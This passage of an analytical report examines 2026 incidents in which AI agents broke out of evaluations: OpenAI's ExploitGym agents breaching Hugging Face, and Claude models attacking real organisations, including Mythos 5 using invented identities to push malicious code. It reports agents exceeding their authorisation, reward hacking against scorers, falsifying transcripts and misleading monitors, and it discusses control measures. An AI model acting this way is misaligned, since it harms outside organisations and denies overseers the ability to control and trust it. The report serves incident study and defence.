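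Such experiments can mislead because a model may recognise that it is being tested. When Anthropic recreated one incident, newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The original incident may also be unrepresentative. Dubach warns that one unusual evaluation with reduced safeguards cannot show how often agents will behave this way. In the July exercises, the makers of the test estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets were impossible to break into by the permitted route, and METR thinks this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. METR's agreed scope covered the effect of the exercise but not whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it had arisen in training, which left much of this question open.

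Of the seven answers, the one about stopping matters most for the label "loss of control", because the stricter definitions exclude any incident in which people stopped the system quickly and for good. The answer about barriers matters most for deciding whether there was a security failure. The other five mainly help people judge what the model might do next. Among these, clear evidence that the model hid its actions from people deserves particular weight, because a system that alters records also weakens the evidence for every other answer.

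### The dispute over human-like language

Several of the questions seem to assume that an AI system can notice, want or hide things. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects that such language misleads. He told the BBC in August 2026 that people naturally use it because the systems are so complicated, but that it carries a lot of risk. According to Ahmed, Seth said that the agents in Anthropic's incidents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". In September the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the July incident as the rise and fall of agent "civilizations". Seth responded in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) that agents follow their code, "just as water finds its way down a slope".

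Much of the objection is about responsibility. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Gizmodo's *Podcaster's viral post about the Hugging Face hack sparks debate* reports Seth's concern that Patel's account could distract from lax sandboxing and lead some people to conclude that AI systems are conscious and deserve legal rights. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, similarly argues that words such as "wanting" can bring in assumptions about sentience, and that the real danger is inadequate safeguards.

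Others find human terms hard to avoid, or even useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Axios that the agents aren't human, but that it is extremely hard to discuss the incident without describing them in human terms. Goedecke argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that human terms predict behaviour better than mechanical ones. Saying that a chess program is trying to protect its king explains its move better than saying that it is multiplying numbers, and doesn't require believing that the program has feelings. Using human terms doesn't excuse anyone, either. Goedecke points out that if overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face, the company would still be to blame, even though interns have minds.

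Seth is right that the language can hide human decisions, but the comparison with water leaves out that a model's behaviour can change with the information it has, which the tests depend on. Water takes the same path down a slope whoever owns the land, whereas one Claude model went ahead with an attack much less often in reruns that contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Investigators can measure this sensitivity without deciding whether the model believes anything.

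Most of the questions can be phrased in terms of behaviour alone, and those about barriers, stopping and repair already are. For who chose the act, investigators can ask which instructions preceded it and whether they called for it. For the signs, they can ask whether information about the boundary reached the model, and whether the model acts differently without that information. For concealment, they can ask whether the system made records false or incomplete, and whether it did so more when people were likely to read them.

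The question about aims is the exception, because an investigator can check whether each step contributed to the task but can only infer what other purpose the steps served. METR's counts of the agents' motives, for example, are based on what the agents wrote. Under Dubach's labels, any answer to this question would normally be "assessed" rather than "confirmed".

### Both failures, either or neither

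An incident can be a security failure, a loss of control, both or neither, because protective measures can hold or break whether or not people can still stop the system. Rao's *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident* describes an argument over July that instead puts machine civilisation at one extreme and an ordinary cybersecurity failure at the other.

Suppose a retailer has an AI agent manage its customer database, and the agent deletes the database. The table gives four ways this could have happened.

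| | People could still stop the agent | People could not reliably stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Protective measures held** | Neither failure: the agent misread an ambiguous instruction, and stopped when the manager objected | Loss of control only: the agent ignored an order to stop, using access that the company had given it |
| **Protective measures broke** | Security failure only: a thief with a stolen password ordered the deletion | Both failures: staff blocked the agent's account, and it signed in with a password it had found and carried on |

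The right-hand column uses "loss of control" without any minimum of harm. On Stix and colleagues' scale both events there would be deviations.

Three of these versions are worth following through all seven questions. In the first, the thief signs in as the manager and orders the agent to delete everything. In the second, the manager writes "clear out the old customer records", meaning customers who have bought nothing for five years. The company changed systems in the spring, and the agent treats everything from before the change as old. In the third, the manager gives the same instruction, sees within a minute what is happening and writes "stop". The manager receives the reply "understood", but the deletion continues for 40 minutes until an engineer blocks the agent's account.

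| Question | Stolen password | Ambiguous instruction | Continues after "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the act? | The thief | The agent, interpreting loose wording | The agent, against a plain order once the manager had objected |
| Barrier or open path? | The thief got past the sign-in check | Open path: the agent had permission to delete | Open path |
| Signs and change of course? | No signs: the order seemed to come from the manager | It stopped at the first objection | It had a clear sign and carried on |
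| Aim beyond the task? | No | No | Probably not: it was finishing the job |
| Hiding or resistance? | No | No | Possibly: the reply was false reassurance |
| Could people stop it? | Yes, once they noticed | Yes, at once | Only by blocking its account |
| Would a repair be enough? | Yes, with a new password and a second sign-in check | In part: narrower permissions would limit the damage from later misreadings | Perhaps not: the model might ignore orders elsewhere |

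The AI hardly matters in the stolen-password version, since the thief could have deleted the records by hand. The ambiguous-instruction version is harder to classify. It involved a small case of misalignment, and a strict security auditor might say that the company should never have let an agent delete so much without approval. Still, no protective measure failed, and the manager's objection worked.

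In the third version, the investigator should first find out whether the order to stop ever reached the model. The harness may have sent the reply automatically and held back the manager's message until the task was finished. If so, people still could not stop the agent, but the model did not disobey anyone, and repairing the harness would probably be enough. If the model did receive the order, the investigator should look at what it did immediately afterwards as well as 40 minutes later. In Anthropic's reruns, one model usually stopped when it had just been reminded of its limits, but stopped less than half the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.

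### The insider comparison

Security specialists use the term "insider threat" for the danger from people with legitimate access, such as a bookkeeper who embezzles from the firm. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026), who runs Microsoft, proposes treating AI models the same way. Without assuming that models are malicious, he argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence, and that companies have spent decades learning to manage such actors by establishing their identity, limiting their privileges and logging what they do.

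Nadella says the controls must sit outside the model because, under a security principle from the 1970s, a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. A readable chain of thought is essential but not dependable enough on its own. Using models to check one another also helps, but it can leave a company with one opaque model monitoring another. So Nadella also wants records that people can read and no model can alter, and an authorised person who can always pause or shut down a model mid-task.

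This covers the retailer's third version well. The agent had proper access, no outsider was involved, and the remedy was a way to stop the agent without its cooperation. It also avoids the dispute over language, since a company can limit an agent's privileges without deciding whether the agent wants anything.

An AI agent differs from a dishonest employee in several ways. A company can deter an employee with the prospect of dismissal or prison, but it is not clear that anything comparable restrains an agent. Dismissing a dishonest bookkeeper removes the problem, whereas a company that shuts down one agent may have thousands more running the same model, with the same tendencies. Employers also rely on colleagues to report what they see, but when METR searched its July transcripts for agents that considered alerting people to what other agents were doing, it found between three and six, and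 none of them did so.

Nadella explicitly sets aside "the hard problem of alignment", so he leaves open whether the model would do the same elsewhere. That is reasonable for a company securing its own systems, where good containment may be enough whatever the model's tendencies. It is less satisfactory for the model's developer, whose customers will run the model in many environments, some of them badly built.

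Investigators can try to closely recreate the situation in which a model misbehaved, change one detail, and see whether it misbehaves again, and they can repeat this hundreds of times. This is one advantage over investigating a human insider, such as a bookkeeper who stole money, because they cannot rerun the morning of the theft with one letter in the post changed.

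## Applying the tests to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI and METR published separate accounts of the July incident on 26 August 2026. OpenAI used its own records to reconstruct events from the spring to the clean-up. METR, working with Redwood Research, focused on one week in July, examining what the agents did, what they wrote about it and how they worked together. OpenAI drew on METR's findings for its report, but METR did not see that report before publication.

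The evaluation behind the incident, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got in. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

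### From a missing file to a break-in

The first signs came in training, during office work rather than hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on linked files it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to get online through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a file about proteins, left a note in the same service asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and leaving their own. They did not have to bypass any security to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login to the service.

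By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed some of this forbidden access and saw an agent using the improvised message board. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the software service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents kept their access for another week, until their traffic brought the service down on 4 July. After a second alert, on 5 July, responders found the administrator-level intrusion. They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and had a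 rebuilt version running on 6 July. The leaders who handled the second alert did not know about the message board that responders had seen after the first alert, eight days earlier. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. That evening, an agent using the name PHASEONE10841, which had concluded that its task was impossible, asked for ideas on a message board that other agents could see. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on the board, although OpenAI had intended each of them to work alone.

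On 9 July agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. The next day one agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them on the board. On 11 July agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get more credentials and then run their own commands. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data before Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July.

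OpenAI still did not know. On 13 July agents regained administrator access to its own software service. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July agents running a different internal model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity. They used these to regain administrator access, then took control of a research computing cluster.

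An alert that day finally led OpenAI to begin stopping ExploitGym runs. On 20 July its responders found that credentials in the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. They told Hugging Face and finished blocking the evaluation. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. By 23 July it had shut down the work it knew of using this family of research models and had locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

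### Why the agents kept going

The 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, though not necessarily all of them. The test makers' estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of tasks were impossible is higher than the share left unsolved. If that estimate is right, models must have "solved" some impossible tasks by unintended routes. This could easily have gone unnoticed, because OpenAI's scoring checked only whether the flag was correct.

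An agent given an impossible task could have reported failure, but the research model rarely did. OpenAI had also let some agents reason far more than it allows in its public products, to measure the most they could do. The longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to search its surroundings and find the message board.

Training had also rewarded agents for going out of bounds. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. Another agent had to publish a social media post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time there, and training rewarded that too. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind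 the research model and found that this kind of probing had increased as training went on, and that data sharing between agents through improvised channels had risen sharply. OpenAI thinks the sharing grew out of training in which agents worked together through an approved tool.

These tendencies reinforced one another. Agents given impossible tasks had no legitimate way to succeed, but they kept searching for one. They had also learned to reward hack when the intended route failed. The message board then let a stuck agent use whatever another agent had found.

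Even so, the agents could have stopped early. METR found that they developed a universal cheat within four hours by working out how ExploitGym generates its flags. OpenAI's scoring would have accepted flags generated this way. But some agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which says that an agent must use the intended flaw as well as obtain the correct flag. They inferred that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They described any agent that had already seen its generated flag as "poisoned".

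The agents therefore began looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate, and many expected to find clues at Hugging Face. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 had written about getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 had written about finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The attack gained them nothing, because they could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had worked out days before.

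OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages that led agents away from their goals. That seems generous because, even if the combination was unexpected, each part was already present in OpenAI's ordinary work. OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence, impossible tasks made up perhaps a third of the test, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

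### The seven questions

The answer to who acted is the AI system, and few findings about the incident are firmer. No person chose the attack. The instructions confined each agent to one flaw in one target, and METR found no sign that anyone had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents did, however, direct one another. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to it. In another case, an agent paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI's staff did not choose the attack, but they made other choices that matter for blame, above all the advice on 27 June to let the run continue.

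The agents used access that was already open, but they also broke through security controls. The notes in May required only a login that OpenAI had issued, and the first Hugging Face credentials were public. In July, however, the agents exploited previously unreported flaws to defeat the controls that kept them in the sandbox and out of the deeper parts of Hugging Face, so both companies suffered a security failure. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, contrasts the July breaches with a British test in which agents acted improperly on the internet without having to escape anything.

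The agents had ample signs that they were exceeding their authorization, and many wrote that they were. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server", and that this did not include Hugging Face. In the sample of transcripts that METR checked for this, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. A few changed course, including one quoted by OpenAI that called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" and declined to join. Another decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first complied.

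These were exceptions. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. Those 533 had already found an unauthorised channel and stayed on it, so their rate of joining might not hold for the rest.

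It is less clear whether the agents had an aim beyond the task. Most of what they did was tied to the evaluation, including the attempts to learn about the scorer. On 19 July, within hours of taking control of OpenAI's research cluster, agents were still working on an assigned challenge, and they captured its flag. But their activity had become much broader than any one task. Of the 100 agents that METR examined, 66 had written about obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 about helping other agents or the group. One wrote that its work had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

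Some agents sacrificed their runs for others, which a system concerned only with its own score would have no reason to do. They did so partly because many of them had given up on succeeding themselves. One with a large allowance left reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and called the sacrifice rational. So the evidence doesn't point to a separate agenda, but it does show agents collecting access because it might prove useful to the group later. That matters for control because broad access can serve many purposes beyond the one an agent first had in mind.

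On concealment, the agents aimed their tampering at the scorer they expected and seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, though they often wrote about getting past automated security checks at both companies. In one of the worst examples of deceiving people that METR found, an agent labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless diagnostic. The published accounts don't describe agents fighting a shutdown. When Hugging Face cut off access, agents that METR quotes noted that their credentials had stopped working, and two of them wrote that they would wait.

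The two investigations are hard to reconcile on one point. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found false command outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Both can be right if the monitors read a different record, but neither account explains the discrepancy. The answer to the question about hiding is therefore yes for automated checks, but only weakly yes for checks by people. The weaker result for people is only slightly reassuring, because they were not watching closely enough to give the agents much reason to hide from them.

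People could stop the agents, but they took a long time to do it. Nearly 12 days passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the first halted runs on 19 July, mostly because people failed to notice what was happening. Once the alert arrived, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping runs, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Earlier, on 27 June, people had received an alert and traced it to the right evaluation, but decided to let the evaluation run. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though this would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the evaluation.

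The first repair also did not last, and agents regained administrator access on 13 and 19 July. Shutting down the evaluation and the models worked much better, though responders still had to remove 22 administrator accounts on 20 July that agents had created. OpenAI lost reliable control of its test for most of two weeks but could still switch the agents off throughout.

The last question is whether repairing the environment would have been enough. Better isolation would probably have protected Hugging Face. Instructions mattered too. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that models attacked infrastructure less than a hundredth as often with the instructions and control software from its commercial products. With the same reduction in July, about seven agents might have attacked instead of 700. This estimate is rough because agents recruited one another, and a single discovery could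 draw in hundreds more agents.

But more than one model behaved this way, and in more than one test. In May, agents filling in a spreadsheet had tried to get around their restrictions. The model that took over the research cluster on 19 July was different from the one that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. It belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing to release, though its later training differed. A repair would have prevented most of the harm, but the models would still have been inclined to try the same thing in the next weakly secured environment.

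For OpenAI, the incident was both a security failure and a loss of control, provided that loss of control requires no minimum harm or duration. For Hugging Face, it was only a security failure, because Hugging Face never had control of the agents. The incident does not meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. On Apollo's scale it was most likely a deviation, as nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1.4 billion. OpenAI calls the incident a warning that current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", which leaves open whether this was one.

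### The argument that OpenAI skipped the basics

Many security professionals would consider most of these questions irrelevant. In IT Brew's *Should IT pros worry about rogue AI agents?*, Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs the identity-verification company Trua, called incidents like OpenAI's "purely governance and operational failure". SC Media's *Four AI agent governance mistakes to avoid* (2026) also describes the incident as a governance failure at its core. On this view, the incident happened because OpenAI gave powerful software too much access and too little supervision.

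OpenAI's own report supplies a good deal of evidence for this:

- Many separate workloads used the same login to the software service.
- That service could reach the internet, although the agents using it were not supposed to.
- OpenAI already ran monitors that read models' chain of thought, but not on these evaluations.
- Keys and code from the earlier intrusion were still readable on 19 July.
- One of the flaws that agents used that day was already public.

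Understanding any of these weaknesses doesn't require a theory of how models behave, and a competent auditor could have objected to most of them before the tests began. OpenAI largely concedes this, saying that the agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that the old fundamentals matter as much as ever.

Some of the details fit less well. The assigned goal was narrow and the agents ignored its limits, whereas Ananthanpillai blamed "open-ended goals". OpenAI also had monitoring, which raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, although Ananthanpillai described "zero continuous external verification". The basic failure was more the decision to keep the evaluation running after an alert than a lack of alerts. Installing updates could not have closed every hole, because even the software's makers did not know about several of the flaws. Further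 defences might have covered those flaws, but OpenAI had too few that worked independently of one another.

Security professionals disagree on this. Garret Gross of the security company Portnox told SecurityBrief UK that the conversation is about "building the right access control for agents". In the same article, Nik Kairinos, who runs RAIDS AI, said that a leading AI company had shown it could "lose control", and called for the incident to be a defining moment for AI safety. Executives interviewed for *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) took a position in between. They thought that cases like this might not apply broadly to businesses that don't test advanced hacking models, but that no business should rely on an AI provider's built-in safeguards.

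The main objection to blaming the incident on skipped security basics is that this explains why the agents succeeded but not why hundreds of them tried. Agents on the same board had the same weaknesses within reach, yet most joined the attack and a few refused, so the environment alone cannot explain what they did. The training records also support this objection, since the rate of probing rose while a model was learning. An organisation that fixed every item on the list would be safer, but it would still be running agents that look for a way out when they get stuck, and it would depend on its defences working every time.

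The principle that defences should be designed for a resourceful intruder, whatever its motive, is sound for Hugging Face, which had no control over how OpenAI trained its models. It is a weaker answer for OpenAI, which built both the intruder and the defences meant to contain it, and could have changed either. The view that OpenAI skipped basic security measures is mostly right about what the company should have fixed first. But when people treat it as the whole explanation, it can encourage them to overlook the attack's implications, which Platformer complained in the following weeks that few people seemed ready to acknowledge.

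### What the investigators could not examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the outside investigation. They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits. If they had stopped on schedule, they would have understated the agents' concealment. OpenAI later estimated that the roughly 285 transcripts they had by the second visit contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant agent activity. The final set of about 1,300 contained a little over 90 per cent, and METR learned only at that stage that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their records.

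OpenAI chose the period METR examined, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The account of the May messages and of the takeover on 19 July therefore relies on OpenAI's statements, supported by CrowdStrike, which OpenAI had hired to assist its lawyers. This affects some of the seven answers more than others. METR's evidence covers who acted, what signs they had and whom they tried to deceive, but the evidence that the behaviour arose in training and then reappeared in a different model comes from OpenAI.

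METR also could not run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers had no access either. This precaution was sensible, but it ruled out resampling, which might have shown whether a clearer warning or an explicit order to stop would have changed what the agents did. Without resampling, investigators had to rely heavily on what agents had written at the time.

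The terms of the investigation gave OpenAI some influence over the published report. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and it limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also acknowledged that, while drafting, it had considered that a serious investigation might discourage other companies from inviting one, but said it stood by its conclusions.

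According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue asked OpenAI in July to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study. The two August reports provided much of that detail, but outsiders still cannot check most of the transcripts themselves. The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is probably what a government deciding how urgently to act would most like to know.

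## Applying the tests to models that left misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), described how Claude models had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests. The company judged the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. By 9 September it had changed its verdict, mainly because it had studied the first three incidents more closely, though it had also found a fourth.

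### Four break-ins

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a flag from a fictional network. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, and Claude ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products.

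In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the harness kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it entered an unrelated third party's machine, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information.

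In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. One of them leaked the credentials that Mythos 5 then used to enter a company's live database.

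An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses for other targets and broke into one company's application. It later identified the company as real and stopped.

Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations in the July report before it was published, and neither had noticed anything.

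### From operational failure to misalignment

Anthropic had reasonable grounds for its July verdict. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models had not broken out of a sandbox, and they had kept to the exercise. They had also acted on false information from Anthropic, so it was arguably reasonable for them to believe that real systems were simulated. The newest of the three models had stopped on its own, which gave Anthropic some hope that more advanced models would behave better.

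On 31 August Anthropic described the incidents as a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. These were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic published the full case on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It kept the operational explanation and found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

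The July search also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The January incident was in that set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found nothing else as serious as the four incidents Anthropic already knew about. An AI reviewer can miss things, but this one did find all four of those incidents.

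The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the common supplier as the main lesson, describing a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. The shared supplier explains why all four models had a connection they should not have had, but not why they responded to it so differently.

| Model | What it made of signs that its target was real | How the attack ended | What stopped it in reruns |
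|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Almost always treated the machines as part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of text | Anthropic has not rerun this incident |
| Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding | A clear statement that it had no permission |
| Mythos 5 | Mostly explained the signs away as features of a simulation | The session timed out | A plain statement that it was on the public internet, or usually a reminder of the rules just before it acted |
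| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and later recognised a real company | It stopped by itself | A statement, placed in its own reasoning, that the target was real |

### How Anthropic studied what the models believed

Anthropic reached its July verdict by reading the models' chain of thought. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then argued that the internet it had reached must be fake, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. When security scanners installed the package, the model described them as scripted parts of the exercise. Taken at face value, this reasoning shows that the model made an honest mistake.

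To check whether the mistake was a natural one, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent of it probably came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so about only 1 per cent during the incident. For the research model, in the stretch where it was debating the question, the figures were 66 and 31 per cent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original Mythos 5 was busy with its exercise and often wrote nothing on the subject. But the original described 72 per cent of the evidence as simulated, so inattention cannot account for most of the gap.

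Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero, even though the evidence that the internet was real had been growing. The model admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, and in 13 per cent otherwise.

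Opus 4.7's answers were harder to interpret. In three-quarters of them, it said it had permission to attack the real company. When Anthropic then asked who exactly had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none. It may have been able to work out the truth earlier if it had tried, but the pointed questions may also have led it to agree.

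Anthropic tested whether a false belief had caused the PyPI attack by resampling from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. If the belief had caused the attack, evidence correcting it should reduce the number of attacks. When Anthropic added signs that the system was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. This is the strongest evidence against the July verdict.

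The belief did matter, however. When Anthropic added a line stating that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So it would stop if it was certain the access was real, but not if it thought this was only very likely. Most people would expect an employee to stop well before being certain.

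Further evidence that the company was real did not change how Opus 4.7 behaved, which is unsurprising because the model had already stated that it was real. Whether it had permission made a large difference. The model acted against the company in about 69 per cent of unaltered reruns, but in only 23 per cent when the company's own system displayed a notice forbidding access, and in those cases it mostly just read pages or data. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

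Resampling greatly weakened the most encouraging fact in the July report, the research model's decision to stop. Anthropic restarted the model from the moment it recognised a real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. If the model had that same chance of stopping in every ten actions, independent of what it had done before, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If whatever kept it going once also kept it going the next time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The model stopped far more reliably when the instructions let it quit without penalty if the environment had broken. It took that option every time, within four steps of finding its target gone.

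Resampling has its own weaknesses. The altered evidence may look odd in its new setting, and an AI system has to simulate the outside world's responses. A rerun also begins partway through, so the model starts with a record of its earlier misconduct and may continue it. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to continue also contributed to the problem in the original runs.

Finally, Anthropic used a tool that translates the models' internal activity into sentences. At 44 of the 234 points in the run where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool's output suggested that the model was registering it as real. Because such tools are unreliable, Anthropic treats this as only weak support for biased reasoning. The case would be about as strong without it.

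Together, these methods changed which model seemed most worrying. In July, Opus 4.7 looked worst because it had recognised a real company and carried on. It now looks better than Mythos 5 because it described its situation more accurately and responded to a lack of permission.

The bias also matters for supervision, because a model's mistaken reasoning can evidently mislead a monitor even when the model isn't trying to deceive it. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, an AI system that reads transcripts after the event, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, apparently because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour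 reliably.

### The British test, where internet access was deliberate

The July verdict depended heavily on the false statement in Anthropic's prompts. An incident in Britain offers a check on that verdict, because there the models' internet access was intentional. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models through hacking exercises 122 times. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

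In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods first and failed. It then decided that it had to go through an open-source project to reach the flag, though the project's maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted a malicious change to the project's code and invented several people to press for its approval. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the model passed the problem off as an honest mistake while again trying to get the same code accepted. The maintainer never accepted the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

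Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic rated the case about as serious as the PyPI one.

UK AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, faulty instructions made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules, and UK AISI had not told the agents to keep off the open internet or to leave outsiders alone. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended. This counts against explaining the behavior only by Anthropic's false statement or by impossible tasks, though both probably made matters worse.

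A second inquiry, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined why Mythos 5 did it. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack on the open-source project and made versions of it with up to 16 added pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With each version, they both asked the model about the attack and let it continue in a simulation.

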